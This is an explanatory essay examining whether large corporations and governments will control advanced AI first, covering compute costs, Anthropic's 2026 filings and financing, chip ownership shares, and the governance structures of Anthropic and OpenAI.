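# Why large corporations and governments may be the first to control advanced AI, and who benefits

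## What is being claimed, and what counts as control?

The most capable AI systems run on so many specialised computer chips that few organisations can afford them. Some economists, AI safety researchers and critics of the technology industry infer that large companies and governments will control advanced AI first, and will get a disproportionate share of its benefits and the power it brings. This inference has several steps, and people who accept one often reject the next.

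### Frontier models, training and inference

General-purpose AI is software that can do many different tasks, such as drafting a contract, writing computer code or describing a photograph, whereas earlier systems usually did only one. Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a comparison of national rules, reserves the term for models at or near the state of the art. A model can therefore stop counting as frontier AI when someone builds a better one.

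A model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights, each of which sets how strongly one small processing unit in a network affects another. A developer, meaning the company or institute that makes the model, trains it by feeding the network examples and using an algorithm to adjust the weights when the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. It takes less computing and a good deal of human labour.

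Inference is the computing done each time someone uses the finished model. One answer takes far less computing than a training run, but a service with millions of users needs many chips for inference alone. The computing needed per answer has also grown. For about a decade, AI improved mainly because developers ran bigger training runs. More recently, they have made gains with "reasoning systems", which use more computing per answer because they work through intermediate steps first.

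This computing power is usually called compute. Some developers own theirs and others rent it. Because training and inference both use compute, a shortage of chips stops an organisation from making a frontier model or, if it has obtained one another way, from offering it to many people.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Frontier systems need very large amounts of capital.
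2. Only large firms and states can supply it.
3. Whoever supplies the capital decides the first uses of the systems.
4. Being first brings an advantage that lasts.
5. The aims of these owners differ from the aims of the public.

If all five hold, the benefits of advanced AI and the power that comes with it will be skewed towards the owners.

The premises about capital and its suppliers are empirical, and company accounts and chip counts can largely settle them. The premise about first uses is also empirical, but the evidence is in contracts, charters and laws. Whether an early advantage lasts is a factual question too, but it is partly about the future, so past technologies and the current spread of models give only indirect evidence. The premise about aims is partly a judgment. Anyone can observe what a company or ministry does with AI, but whether that departs from what the public wants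 depends on who counts as the public and what one thinks they deserve. Calling a distribution "skewed" also requires a judgment, because it assumes a fairer one to compare with.

Any of the five premises can be false even if the others are true. The need for capital, for example, seems stronger for frontier models than for the models just behind them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a method called distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher" and gains much of its ability cheaply. Distillation and methods for spreading the work over many sites have made many AI projects less dependent on large central computing facilities. But distillation alone cannot advance the frontier, because the student needs a teacher that already exists. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, similarly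 expect concentration among the most capable models and intense competition among the rest.

Cheap training would not necessarily end concentration. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, lists data, software ecosystems and distribution channels among the assets that give a firm lasting influence over AI. For example, a company whose word processor is already on most office computers can reach users through it, an advantage that a newcomer with an equally good model lacks.

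Young companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train some of the leading models. Korinek and Vipra traced their funding in early 2024 and found that Microsoft backed OpenAI, and that Alphabet and Amazon were among Anthropic's backers. Whether these companies are counterexamples to the claim that only large firms and states can pay therefore depends on whether one counts the developer or its financiers. The claim would be more clearly false if many small investors, or a group of small states, paid for a frontier model and kept a say in it.

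The assumption that whoever pays for an AI system also controls it is easy to overlook, and it is probably the step in the argument that most needs checking case by case. Funders do not always have the right to direct what they fund. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, a non-profit held the majority of OpenAI's profit-making company, and outside investors' returns were capped at an agreed multiple of their investment. Funding and authority were therefore separate, at least on paper. A government may also be able to direct a system by law without having paid for it.

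The market has not looked like a settled monopoly in which one company has a lasting advantage. *Neural Network Effects*, Korinek's 2024 essay for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, counted 14 companies in the frontier field in October of that year. A short lead is still valuable because its holder chooses the first uses and may earn the first profits, but a head start of a few months is not enough to support the conclusion about power.

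The owners' aims may also overlap with other people's interests. A company that sells hospitals an accurate tool for reading scans makes money and helps patients, and an elected government may want roughly what its voters want. If this were generally true, the benefits might spread fairly, but the owners would still hold the power. Philosophers treat that as a problem in its own right, and *Automatic Authorities* (2024) examines why power exercised through automated systems should cause moral concern at all. Marciniak draws a related distinction using evidence on data centres and workplaces, where benefits can reach many people while decisions and financial returns stay with a few. The argument's conclusion treats who gains and who decides as one question, although the answers can differ.

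### Ownership, control and access

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from using "control" to mean three different things. Ownership is a legal claim on an asset or its profits. Control is the power to decide how a system is used. Access is permission to use a system on terms someone else sets.

Suppose a developer rents chips from a cloud company, trains a model on them, and sells access to it to a welfare ministry. The ministry uses the model to sort applications for housing support. The model marks one application for further checks, and the applicant waits months longer than her neighbour.

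| Party | Owns | Controls | Has access to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | The chips and the data centre | Who may rent the chips, and at what price | The model only if it buys the service or its contract provides for it |
| Developer | The model's weights | How the model behaves, who may use it and for what | The chips, on the cloud company's terms |
| Ministry | Its own records | Which decisions the model feeds into, and whether officials can overrule it | The model, on the developer's terms |
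| Applicant | None of it | Nothing directly; perhaps an appeal, and a vote | Nothing, though the result falls on her |

The cloud company owns the expensive hardware but has no say in the applicant's case. It can, however, raise the developer's rent or decline to renew the contract. The ministry is only a customer, yet it has the control that matters most to the applicant, because it chose to use the model for this purpose and could stop. It cannot retrain the model or, in most cases, look inside it. If the developer issues an update that treats some applications differently, the ministry's decisions may change without any official having decided that they should.

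Marciniak uses the term "private governance" for situations like this, in which a firm's contracts and technical choices set conditions that affected people can hardly negotiate. On this account, the danger is greatest when the service matters to people's economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and no effective review exists. The applicant may well face all four conditions. The provider's size is not one of them, and Marciniak says explicitly that concentration does not in itself violate anyone's rights. A small supplier could harm her as much as a large one if the ministry were locked into using it and she had no way to appeal.

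Wider access to AI does not necessarily spread control over it, since a hundred million people can use a model without having any say in the next one. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, reports that avoiding a concentration of power is one of the most prominent arguments for giving outsiders access to AI systems, but adds that even when a large company opens a system up, the people who shape its development are still working towards the company's interests.

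Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, which gives outsiders more than access. Anyone with enough chips can run such a model, change it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Outsiders therefore control their copies, but not what the developer builds next. In internal deployment, by contrast, a developer uses a model inside the company, often before release, and keeps ownership, control and access to itself, although a company that rents it chips may also have some control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes how little outsiders know about internally deployed systems.

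### Who has made the argument

This worry predates the AI industry. In 1948 a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, reviewed a book by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, in the newspaper *Le Monde*. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would use data on markets and public opinion to predict what was likely to happen, making the state the best-informed player in every contest with its citizens. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener answered that such a machine was far too crude to rule anyone by itself, but he feared that "a human being or a block of human beings" might use it to increase their control over everyone else. His fear in that passage is about the machine's owners and their aims, and cost plays no part in it.

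Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, raised the issue of cost in 1976. According to a University of St Andrews lecture, his example was a speech recognition system that might be too expensive even for a large hospital, but that a navy could use to steer ships by voice. It could also be used to listen in on telephone calls. This example contains most of the five-premise argument. It also shows where the argument can fail, since speech recognition later became a standard feature of ordinary phones and wealthy buyers lost their exclusive control. That still leaves open what they did with the technology in the meantime.

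Three groups of writers now make versions of the argument, and they are not worried about the same thing.

Economists who study market structure point out that a developer pays for training once, while each further answer costs little by comparison, so the firm with the most customers can spread the initial cost most thinly. The same model can also serve law firms, clinics and travel agents. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) argues that large upfront costs and economies of scale could leave AI to a small number of well-funded organisations and block newcomers. These economists worry mostly about the familiar harms of weak competition, and about firms using a strong position in chips or cloud services to gain one in models. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) links this to growth, because many economists who expect productivity gains from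 AI assume that powerful tools will be affordable and widely available. Some economists also look beyond prices. Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) discusses how a concentrated market could turn into an "unprecedented accumulation of power".

*Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) reports that the research institute AI Now regards the technology industry's economic and political power as the core challenge that AI poses. In *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026), Fortunato, an economist at the UN's trade and development body, argues that dominant firms of earlier eras had great economic influence but left competition policy and labour standards largely in public hands, and that this boundary is now blurring. Fortunato offers this as an interpretation and does not measure it. More concretely, Marciniak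 points out that university groups without industrial quantities of compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge what companies claim about their own models, in which case the public would have to take the companies' word.

AI safety writers are concerned with irreversible outcomes. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) warns that if only a few people have material control of AI, the result could be the most severe inequality of wealth and power in history. Either governments or corporations could be responsible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes the concentration of power as a systemic risk, one that can build up as AI spreads through society without any single actor intending it. AI safety writers also face a difficulty that the other groups mostly don't, because spreading control more widely may be dangerous too. Hendrycks and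 colleagues concede that keeping powerful AI in few hands might reduce the risk of terrorism.

If ten companies sold equally good frontier models at falling prices, most of the economists' complaint would disappear. Marciniak and Fortunato could still object if the ten companies set the terms on which schools, ministries and employers used the models. Some safety writers might prefer a market with two suppliers, because a thief or terrorist would have fewer companies to try.

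## What does it cost to build and run a frontier system?

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost about $40 million, counting the value the chips lost during the training run and the electricity they used. It puts the price of buying the chips and the equipment around them at about $800 million. The premise that frontier systems need very large amounts of capital is mainly about this purchase price, because someone has to pay it before there is a model to sell. A developer can rent the chips and equipment, but someone else has to buy them first.

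### Chips, buildings and power

Frontier models run in data centres, which the industry measures by the electrical power their computers can draw. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. *The finances of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research institute Epoch AI, puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre, as of May 2026, at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run.

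Computers are the largest cost. Epoch AI modelled a site filled with Nvidia's GB200 servers, and its published inputs imply that about $24 billion of the $38 billion goes on servers and networking. The other $14 billion or so pays for the building, cooling, electrical substations and cabling. Electricity costs much less, at about $590 million a year. That figure assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, computers that draw 71% of their maximum power on average, and a further 14% for cooling and other overheads. The price of power does not keep small organisations out, though an operator may wait a long time for a grid connection.

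To compare these costs with an annual budget, the purchase price has to be spread over the life of the equipment. If the computers last five years and the building fifteen, dividing the price evenly gives $4.8 billion a year for the computers and $0.9 billion for the building. Running costs bring the total to about $6.6 billion. That leaves out the return investors could have earned elsewhere. Epoch AI includes it by counting 24% of the price of the computers and 13% of the price of the building as a cost each year, which gives a total of about $8.5 billion. This figure depends heavily on how long the chips stay worth running. It rises to about $13 billion if the computers last three years and falls to about $7 billion if they last seven.

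Harvard University spent about $6.4 billion in total in its 2024 financial year. The US National Science Foundation, which funds research in most fields outside medicine, had a budget of about $9 billion that year. A one-gigawatt data centre would cost more than Harvard's whole budget and nearly as much as the foundation's. Neither institution could fund one alongside its other work on these budgets, though a government could give its science agency more money, and a university can do useful AI research with far less than a gigawatt.

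### Experiments, training runs and staff

A developer first tests ideas at smaller scale, generates artificial training data and trains models that never leave the company. It then carries out the final training run, which produces the model that customers use.

That run takes up a small part of the chips' life, so analysts amortise the cost, which means charging the run for its share. If a set of chips costs $1 billion and lasts five years, a three-month run takes a twentieth of its life and costs $50 million plus electricity. Cottier and colleagues used a slightly different rule, because chips lose value mainly when better ones appear. They assumed that a chip is worth about 72% of its price after a year, which gives approximately:

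*cost of run = value of the chips at the start × length of the run in years × 0.32 + energy*

If chips lose value at a continuous rate of 0.32 per year, they keep about 72% of their value after twelve months. A three-month run on $1 billion worth of chips then costs about $80 million plus electricity, and the developer still has chips worth about $920 million when it ends.

Cottier and colleagues applied the method to 41 models released up to the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. The cost of the final training run had grown by 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Using cloud rental prices instead roughly doubled the cost estimates but barely changed the growth rate. Extrapolating from GPT-4, the team forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027.

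Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected developers to spend close to that on a single training run in 2024. This seems to have been too early, at least for OpenAI. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on all the final runs for its released models.

That was only about 10% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute that year. Denain and Wu then looked at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their compute spending to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took an estimated 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Cottier and colleagues had assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. The shares at these three companies imply total spending of roughly 4 to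 10 times what the final run cost. The two measures don't match exactly, since a company's total also includes basic research and models it never released, but the older assumption was probably too low.

The forecast of a billion-dollar training run is harder to check, because developers rarely publish how they divide their compute. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, from Tom's Hardware, gives an estimate that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If its final training runs took the same share of that spending as at the other three companies, they cost between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion in those six months, probably spread over several models. This rough guess makes the forecast plausible but does not confirm it.

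Pioneering costs more than following because experiments are expensive. A follower can read what the leaders publish, study how their models behave, or train on those models' outputs, which is called distillation. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible lets a follower stop trying the alternatives. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should therefore spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, Anthropic's model. Z.ai does not fit, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12% when the training of its Hailuo models is excluded. Denain and Wu called the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide error margins. The companies' budgets differ far more than these shares do. Over a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute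 and Z.ai spent $216 million, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion. But neither MiniMax nor Z.ai was at the frontier, so the difference overstates how much a follower saves in reaching the same point as a leader.

Staff are the other large research cost. For four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, Cottier and colleagues attributed 29–49% of the total development cost to research staff, or 19–33% if equity is excluded. Companies can pay researchers partly in equity, which a university or a ministry cannot offer.

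### Anthropic's accounts

Until recently, most figures of this kind were outsiders' estimates. In October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file in the United States before selling shares to the public. In November it filed an amendment with third-quarter results. The table combines figures from the two filings as reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* and The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*.

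| | 2025 | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.6 billion | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $7.3 billion | $8.9 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Operating loss | About $8 billion | $0.7 billion | $0.6 billion |

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge rather than money it spent. Some investors hold loans they can exchange for Anthropic shares. Those loans became more valuable as the company's valuation rose, and under accounting rules Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss.

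About two thirds of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of the year went to training, research and internal use. Tom's Hardware calculated that inference cost $2.4 billion for paying customers and at most $0.6 billion for free users. The split is approximate, because Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool and does not explain how it divides the cost. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, or 66 cents after marketing and partner fees as well. Research on later models used up that money. An institute without customers would have to get its whole research budget from donors or taxpayers.

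Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter, about $5 billion of it through short-term commitments. The Tribune reports that the company called this short-term capacity significantly more expensive than what it buys under multi-year agreements. An organisation that cannot commit to several years of payments is therefore likely to pay more for the same computing.

At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute, about what it would cost to own and run four or five of the one-gigawatt data centres. In 2023, according to Epoch AI, it spent $433 million, an amount one very rich backer could have covered. OpenAI's costs are of the same order, though the evidence is weaker. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter series by capefearadvisors, cites audited accounts that reached the press without a public filing. According to those accounts, OpenAI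 earned $13.07 billion in 2025 and had costs of $34 billion, close to half of which it paid to Microsoft.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Developers reserve computing capacity years before they use it. Reported totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $417 billion to about $900 billion, mostly because reporters used different versions of the prospectus and added up different things. The first public version left the total blank, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* is based on an earlier confidential draft, and The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* is based on the November amendment.

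| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Compute and infrastructure agreements made since the end of 2025 | Hindustan Times, citing Bloomberg |
| $518 billion | Expected spending with six partners in the confidential draft, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use | CNA |
| $782–807 billion | Reporters' sum of the deals named in the October version, mixing minimum payments, upper limits and estimates | Tom's Hardware |
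| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total of purchase and lease commitments in the November amendment | The Standard |

The $417 billion is the least certain of these figures. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* describes it as the position on 31 December 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the filing, which lists about $55 billion in minimum purchases and about $50 billion in leases not yet begun at that date. Bloomberg's reading, that Anthropic made the $417 billion in agreements after 31 December, fits the filing better.

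The $895.4 billion is the best single figure because it is the company's own, but it leaves out some capacity. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives a total of $900.9 billion and adds $150–175 billion of arrangements without fixed dollar amounts.

Very little of this is due immediately. About $447.5 billion is due before the end of 2030, and $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $81 billion by the end of October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The company can pay for the chips out of sales if revenue keeps growing, but it will owe most of the money even if growth stalls. Amodei said in early 2026 that growing fivefold a year after planning for tenfold could bankrupt the company.

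### Where the money comes from

In November 2026 Anthropic made the largest stock-market debut on record. The public share sale raised $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. Anthropic raised another $26 billion in a private placement, a sale of shares to selected investors, for a total of $107.3 billion. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* lists Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon among the buyers in the placement. All six supply Anthropic with computing capacity or the chips behind it.

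*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion since its founding and still held $131 billion, and concluded that it had spent very little money. This is a fair objection to the idea that building a frontier company consumes hundreds of billions. Beyond what customers paid, Anthropic had used roughly $10 billion of its investors' money, about what one large data centre costs in a year. But the unspent reserve is still useful, because a supplier asked to build tens of billions of dollars' worth of capacity for one customer will presumably want to see that the customer can pay.

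Anthropic's suppliers have also invested in it. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud capacity (Business Standard, *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI*, 2025). Amazon has invested about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion, and both have promised more if certain conditions are met. Critics call these deals circular because the supplier's cash returns to it as sales. The deals can make demand for chips look stronger than it is, and if Anthropic failed, the supplier would lose both an investment and a customer. Anthropic is also funded by revenue from people and firms using Claude, which was well above its compute bill in the third quarter, though the suppliers' own cloud marketplaces brought in nearly half of its revenue in the first half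 of the year.

Anthropic can also use chips without borrowing the money to buy them. A newly created company borrows from banks and investment funds, buys the chips, and leases them to Anthropic. One such deal raised $35 billion, and another, announced in October 2026, was worth $63 billion. Broadcom, which makes the chips, guarantees part of the debt. If Anthropic stops paying on the $63 billion deal, Broadcom covers the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and whatever the equipment sells for, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. If $60 billion were outstanding and the used chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $23.5 billion and the lenders would lose $16.5 billion.

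Broadcom may also lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to cover lease payments. The interest rate would be 9%, or 13% if Anthropic fails to meet agreed revenue conditions. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, said that supplier guarantees may reduce the risk to each lender but concentrate risk in the wider financial system.

The suppliers behind these deals have less spare cash than they used to. Most AI data centres belong to or serve hyperscalers, the few companies that own very large fleets of them. In June 2026, Epoch AI compared the capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment. Spending was growing by about 70% a year and cash flow by about 23%. If those trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. This is a projection,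 so the crossover may not have happened, and the five companies' positions differ.

The Next Web (2026) reported that Amazon had $1.2 billion left after capital expenditure over the twelve months to the end of March 2026, down from about $26 billion a year earlier, even though its operating cash flow rose by 30%. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder, and FactSet (2026) describes all five hyperscalers as turning to debt, share sales and large leases. The largest technology companies can still raise more than almost anyone else, but they are paying for a growing part of the build-out with outside investors' money. Bondholders take on some of the risk but get no vote on what the models do.

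## Who owns the computers, and who governs the companies?

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This concentration supports the premise that only large firms and states can supply the capital for frontier AI. But two of the leading developers own hardly any chips, and investors who put billions into these companies often have little say in running them.

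### The owners of the chips

The 71% is an estimate based partly on sales records, since no public register of AI chips exists. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates how many chips the main manufacturers sold, then uses company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports to divide them among buyers. It converts every chip into H100-equivalents by comparing peak speeds on simple arithmetic. A Google TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 Nvidia H100s, though the real ratio depends on the task.

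The researchers assigned a "significant minority" of chips to unnamed "other" customers, and their figures for Chinese companies leave out smuggled chips. Their estimates of Oracle's purchases before 2025 are particularly uncertain, so the 71% figure is probably more reliable than the size of the rise from 63%. They credited chips to whichever company seems to control them, even where outside investors own part of the data centre, so the 71% is closer to a measure of control than of legal ownership.

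Companies also make nearly all notable AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models released in 2025, 87 of them from industry. Of the other eight, five were collaborations between companies and universities, and only one came from a university alone. Epoch AI judges which models are notable on grounds such as state-of-the-art performance or heavy citation, so the count does not include every model released.

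This is good evidence that universities have fallen behind, but weaker evidence about large firms, because a company can release a notable model without being at the frontier. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released the most notable models, but the list also includes Z.ai, whose yearly spending on research compute was less than a twentieth of OpenAI's.

### The users of the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers were using in December 2025, regardless of who owned it. SpaceX has since bought the developer xAI, now called SpaceXAI.

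| Developer | Median estimate, in H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Its parent company, plus some rented |
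| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its own data centres |

The figure for OpenAI is among the more reliable ones because the company has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies also use chips for other purposes and do not publish how they divide them.

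The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the world's compute is hard to calculate because it is unclear which world total to use. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but that figure includes any chips not yet installed. Manufacturers may record a sale when a chip reaches the firm that assembles the server, some time before it reaches a data centre.

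Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) handles this by assuming a delay. If chips start work three months after their sale, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. If they take six months, the total was about 12 million. The five developers' share is then:

*6.1 million ÷ 16 million = 38%*

*6.1 million ÷ 12 million = 51%*

CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it had cut this to weeks. These times suggest that the larger total and the smaller share are more accurate, although they don't include the time chips spend with server assemblers. But the estimates probably leave out chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and including them might raise the share by about five percentage points.

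So the claim that a few laboratories hold nearly all the world's compute was wrong at the end of 2025. Even if all five developers were at the top of their ranges and only 12 million H100-equivalents were running, their share would have been 73%. The rest probably went to smaller developers, people running open-weight models, and other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose what appears in social media feeds.

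The claim may become more accurate. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's roughly tripled in 2025. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute, keep up that difference in growth, and reach 40% after about two and a half years and 80% within five. This extrapolates from very few data points. As the two companies' share rose, their growth would also depend more on how fast the whole industry could make chips.

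### Landlords and tenants

A developer that rents its chips can lose access to them. SpaceX rents Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. According to SpaceX's prospectus, as cited by capefearadvisors, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month under an agreement that runs to May 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice.

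If SpaceX cancelled, Anthropic would have three months to replace capacity equal to at least a quarter of what it was using at the end of 2025. Rental prices for computing capacity rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. SpaceX also has a motive to cancel, because its own AI division competes with Anthropic. If Anthropic cancelled, SpaceX would lose $15 billion a year in rent and have to find another tenant or use the chips itself.

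A company that rents computers to an AI developer can threaten to raise the price or refuse to renew the contract. If it also develops its own AI, it can threaten to keep scarce chips for its own researchers. These threats are most credible during a shortage, when another customer is waiting. If chips became plentiful, the developer renting them would have the stronger bargaining position.

AI companies that rent computers can protect themselves against losing access by renting from several suppliers. OpenAI once relied mainly on Microsoft but has since signed agreements with Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. Long leases make losing access less likely, and Anthropic has a 20-year lease on a site in Kentucky owned by TeraWulf. Companies can also buy chips, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's in 2026.

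Cloud providers may also depend on the AI companies that rent their computers. Much of Anthropic's compute is at an Amazon campus in Indiana, which had Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s at the end of 2025. If Anthropic left, Amazon would need another customer willing to use its Trainium2 chips. Amazon also has an investment in Anthropic at stake. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google each held Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion at the price set for its stock-market listing.

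A shareholder that size could normally expect considerable influence over a company's decisions. But Anthropic's strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google, mainly hold shares without general voting rights, so any influence they have must come from their contracts and from Anthropic's need for chips.

### Who decides at Anthropic?

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate the right to profits from the right to vote. Lichtenberg (2026) describes them in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, using the company's prospectus.

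| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, capped at 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, from a single share | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
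| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | None |

The seven co-founders decide by majority how to vote their Class F share, so any four of them can direct it. If every Class A vote went in favor of a merger but four co-founders directed the Class F share against it, the merger would fail by 50.1% to 49.9%. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's personal stake after the listing at about 3.2% of Class A, which carries 1.6% of the total vote. The founders' control therefore comes almost entirely from the Class F share, and they would keep it even if they gave away nearly all their other shares. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity.

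If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, which leaves the decision to ordinary shareholders. Founder control ends only when fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days, so five would have to leave first. If three stayed and the majority rule still applied, two people could direct more than half the votes.

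The founders' share, which has no time limit, was a late addition. *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (Legal 500, 2026), a lawyer's comparison of Anthropic's successive drafts, notes that the first draft had no such share and left control with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 to keep the company to its stated purpose of developing AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. In October 2026 they were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and a fifth seat was empty. The trustees elect and can remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. They cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, so they would have to act through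 the directors they choose.

The trust can lose its majority when one of its seats is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), based on a reading of the company's certificate of incorporation shortly before the listing, reports that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so an empty seat could give Amodei the deciding vote on a board that the trust was supposed to control.

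It is also unclear how secure the trust is. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by people who helped design the trust, describes a safeguard that lets a large majority of shareholders override the arrangement, with the required majority growing over time. The trust agreement itself is not public, and loops found no equivalent provision in the certificate. After reading the 2026 prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. On that reading, the trust is well protected against outside investors but less so against the people whose decisions it is meant to check.

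### Control at the other developers

OpenAI combines a non-profit foundation with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's foundation is meant to keep control of the business, as Anthropic's trust is meant to do there, but public officials have a larger role at OpenAI. OpenAI reached an agreement with state attorneys general in October 2025 and would need to go back to them to change the agreement's terms.

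A critic interviewed by Fortune (2026) expected OpenAI to ask for changes to its structure if that structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price. This is only a prediction, but the weakness is real, because a company that can renegotiate a promise has the most reason to do so when it needs money, and frontier developers need a great deal of it.

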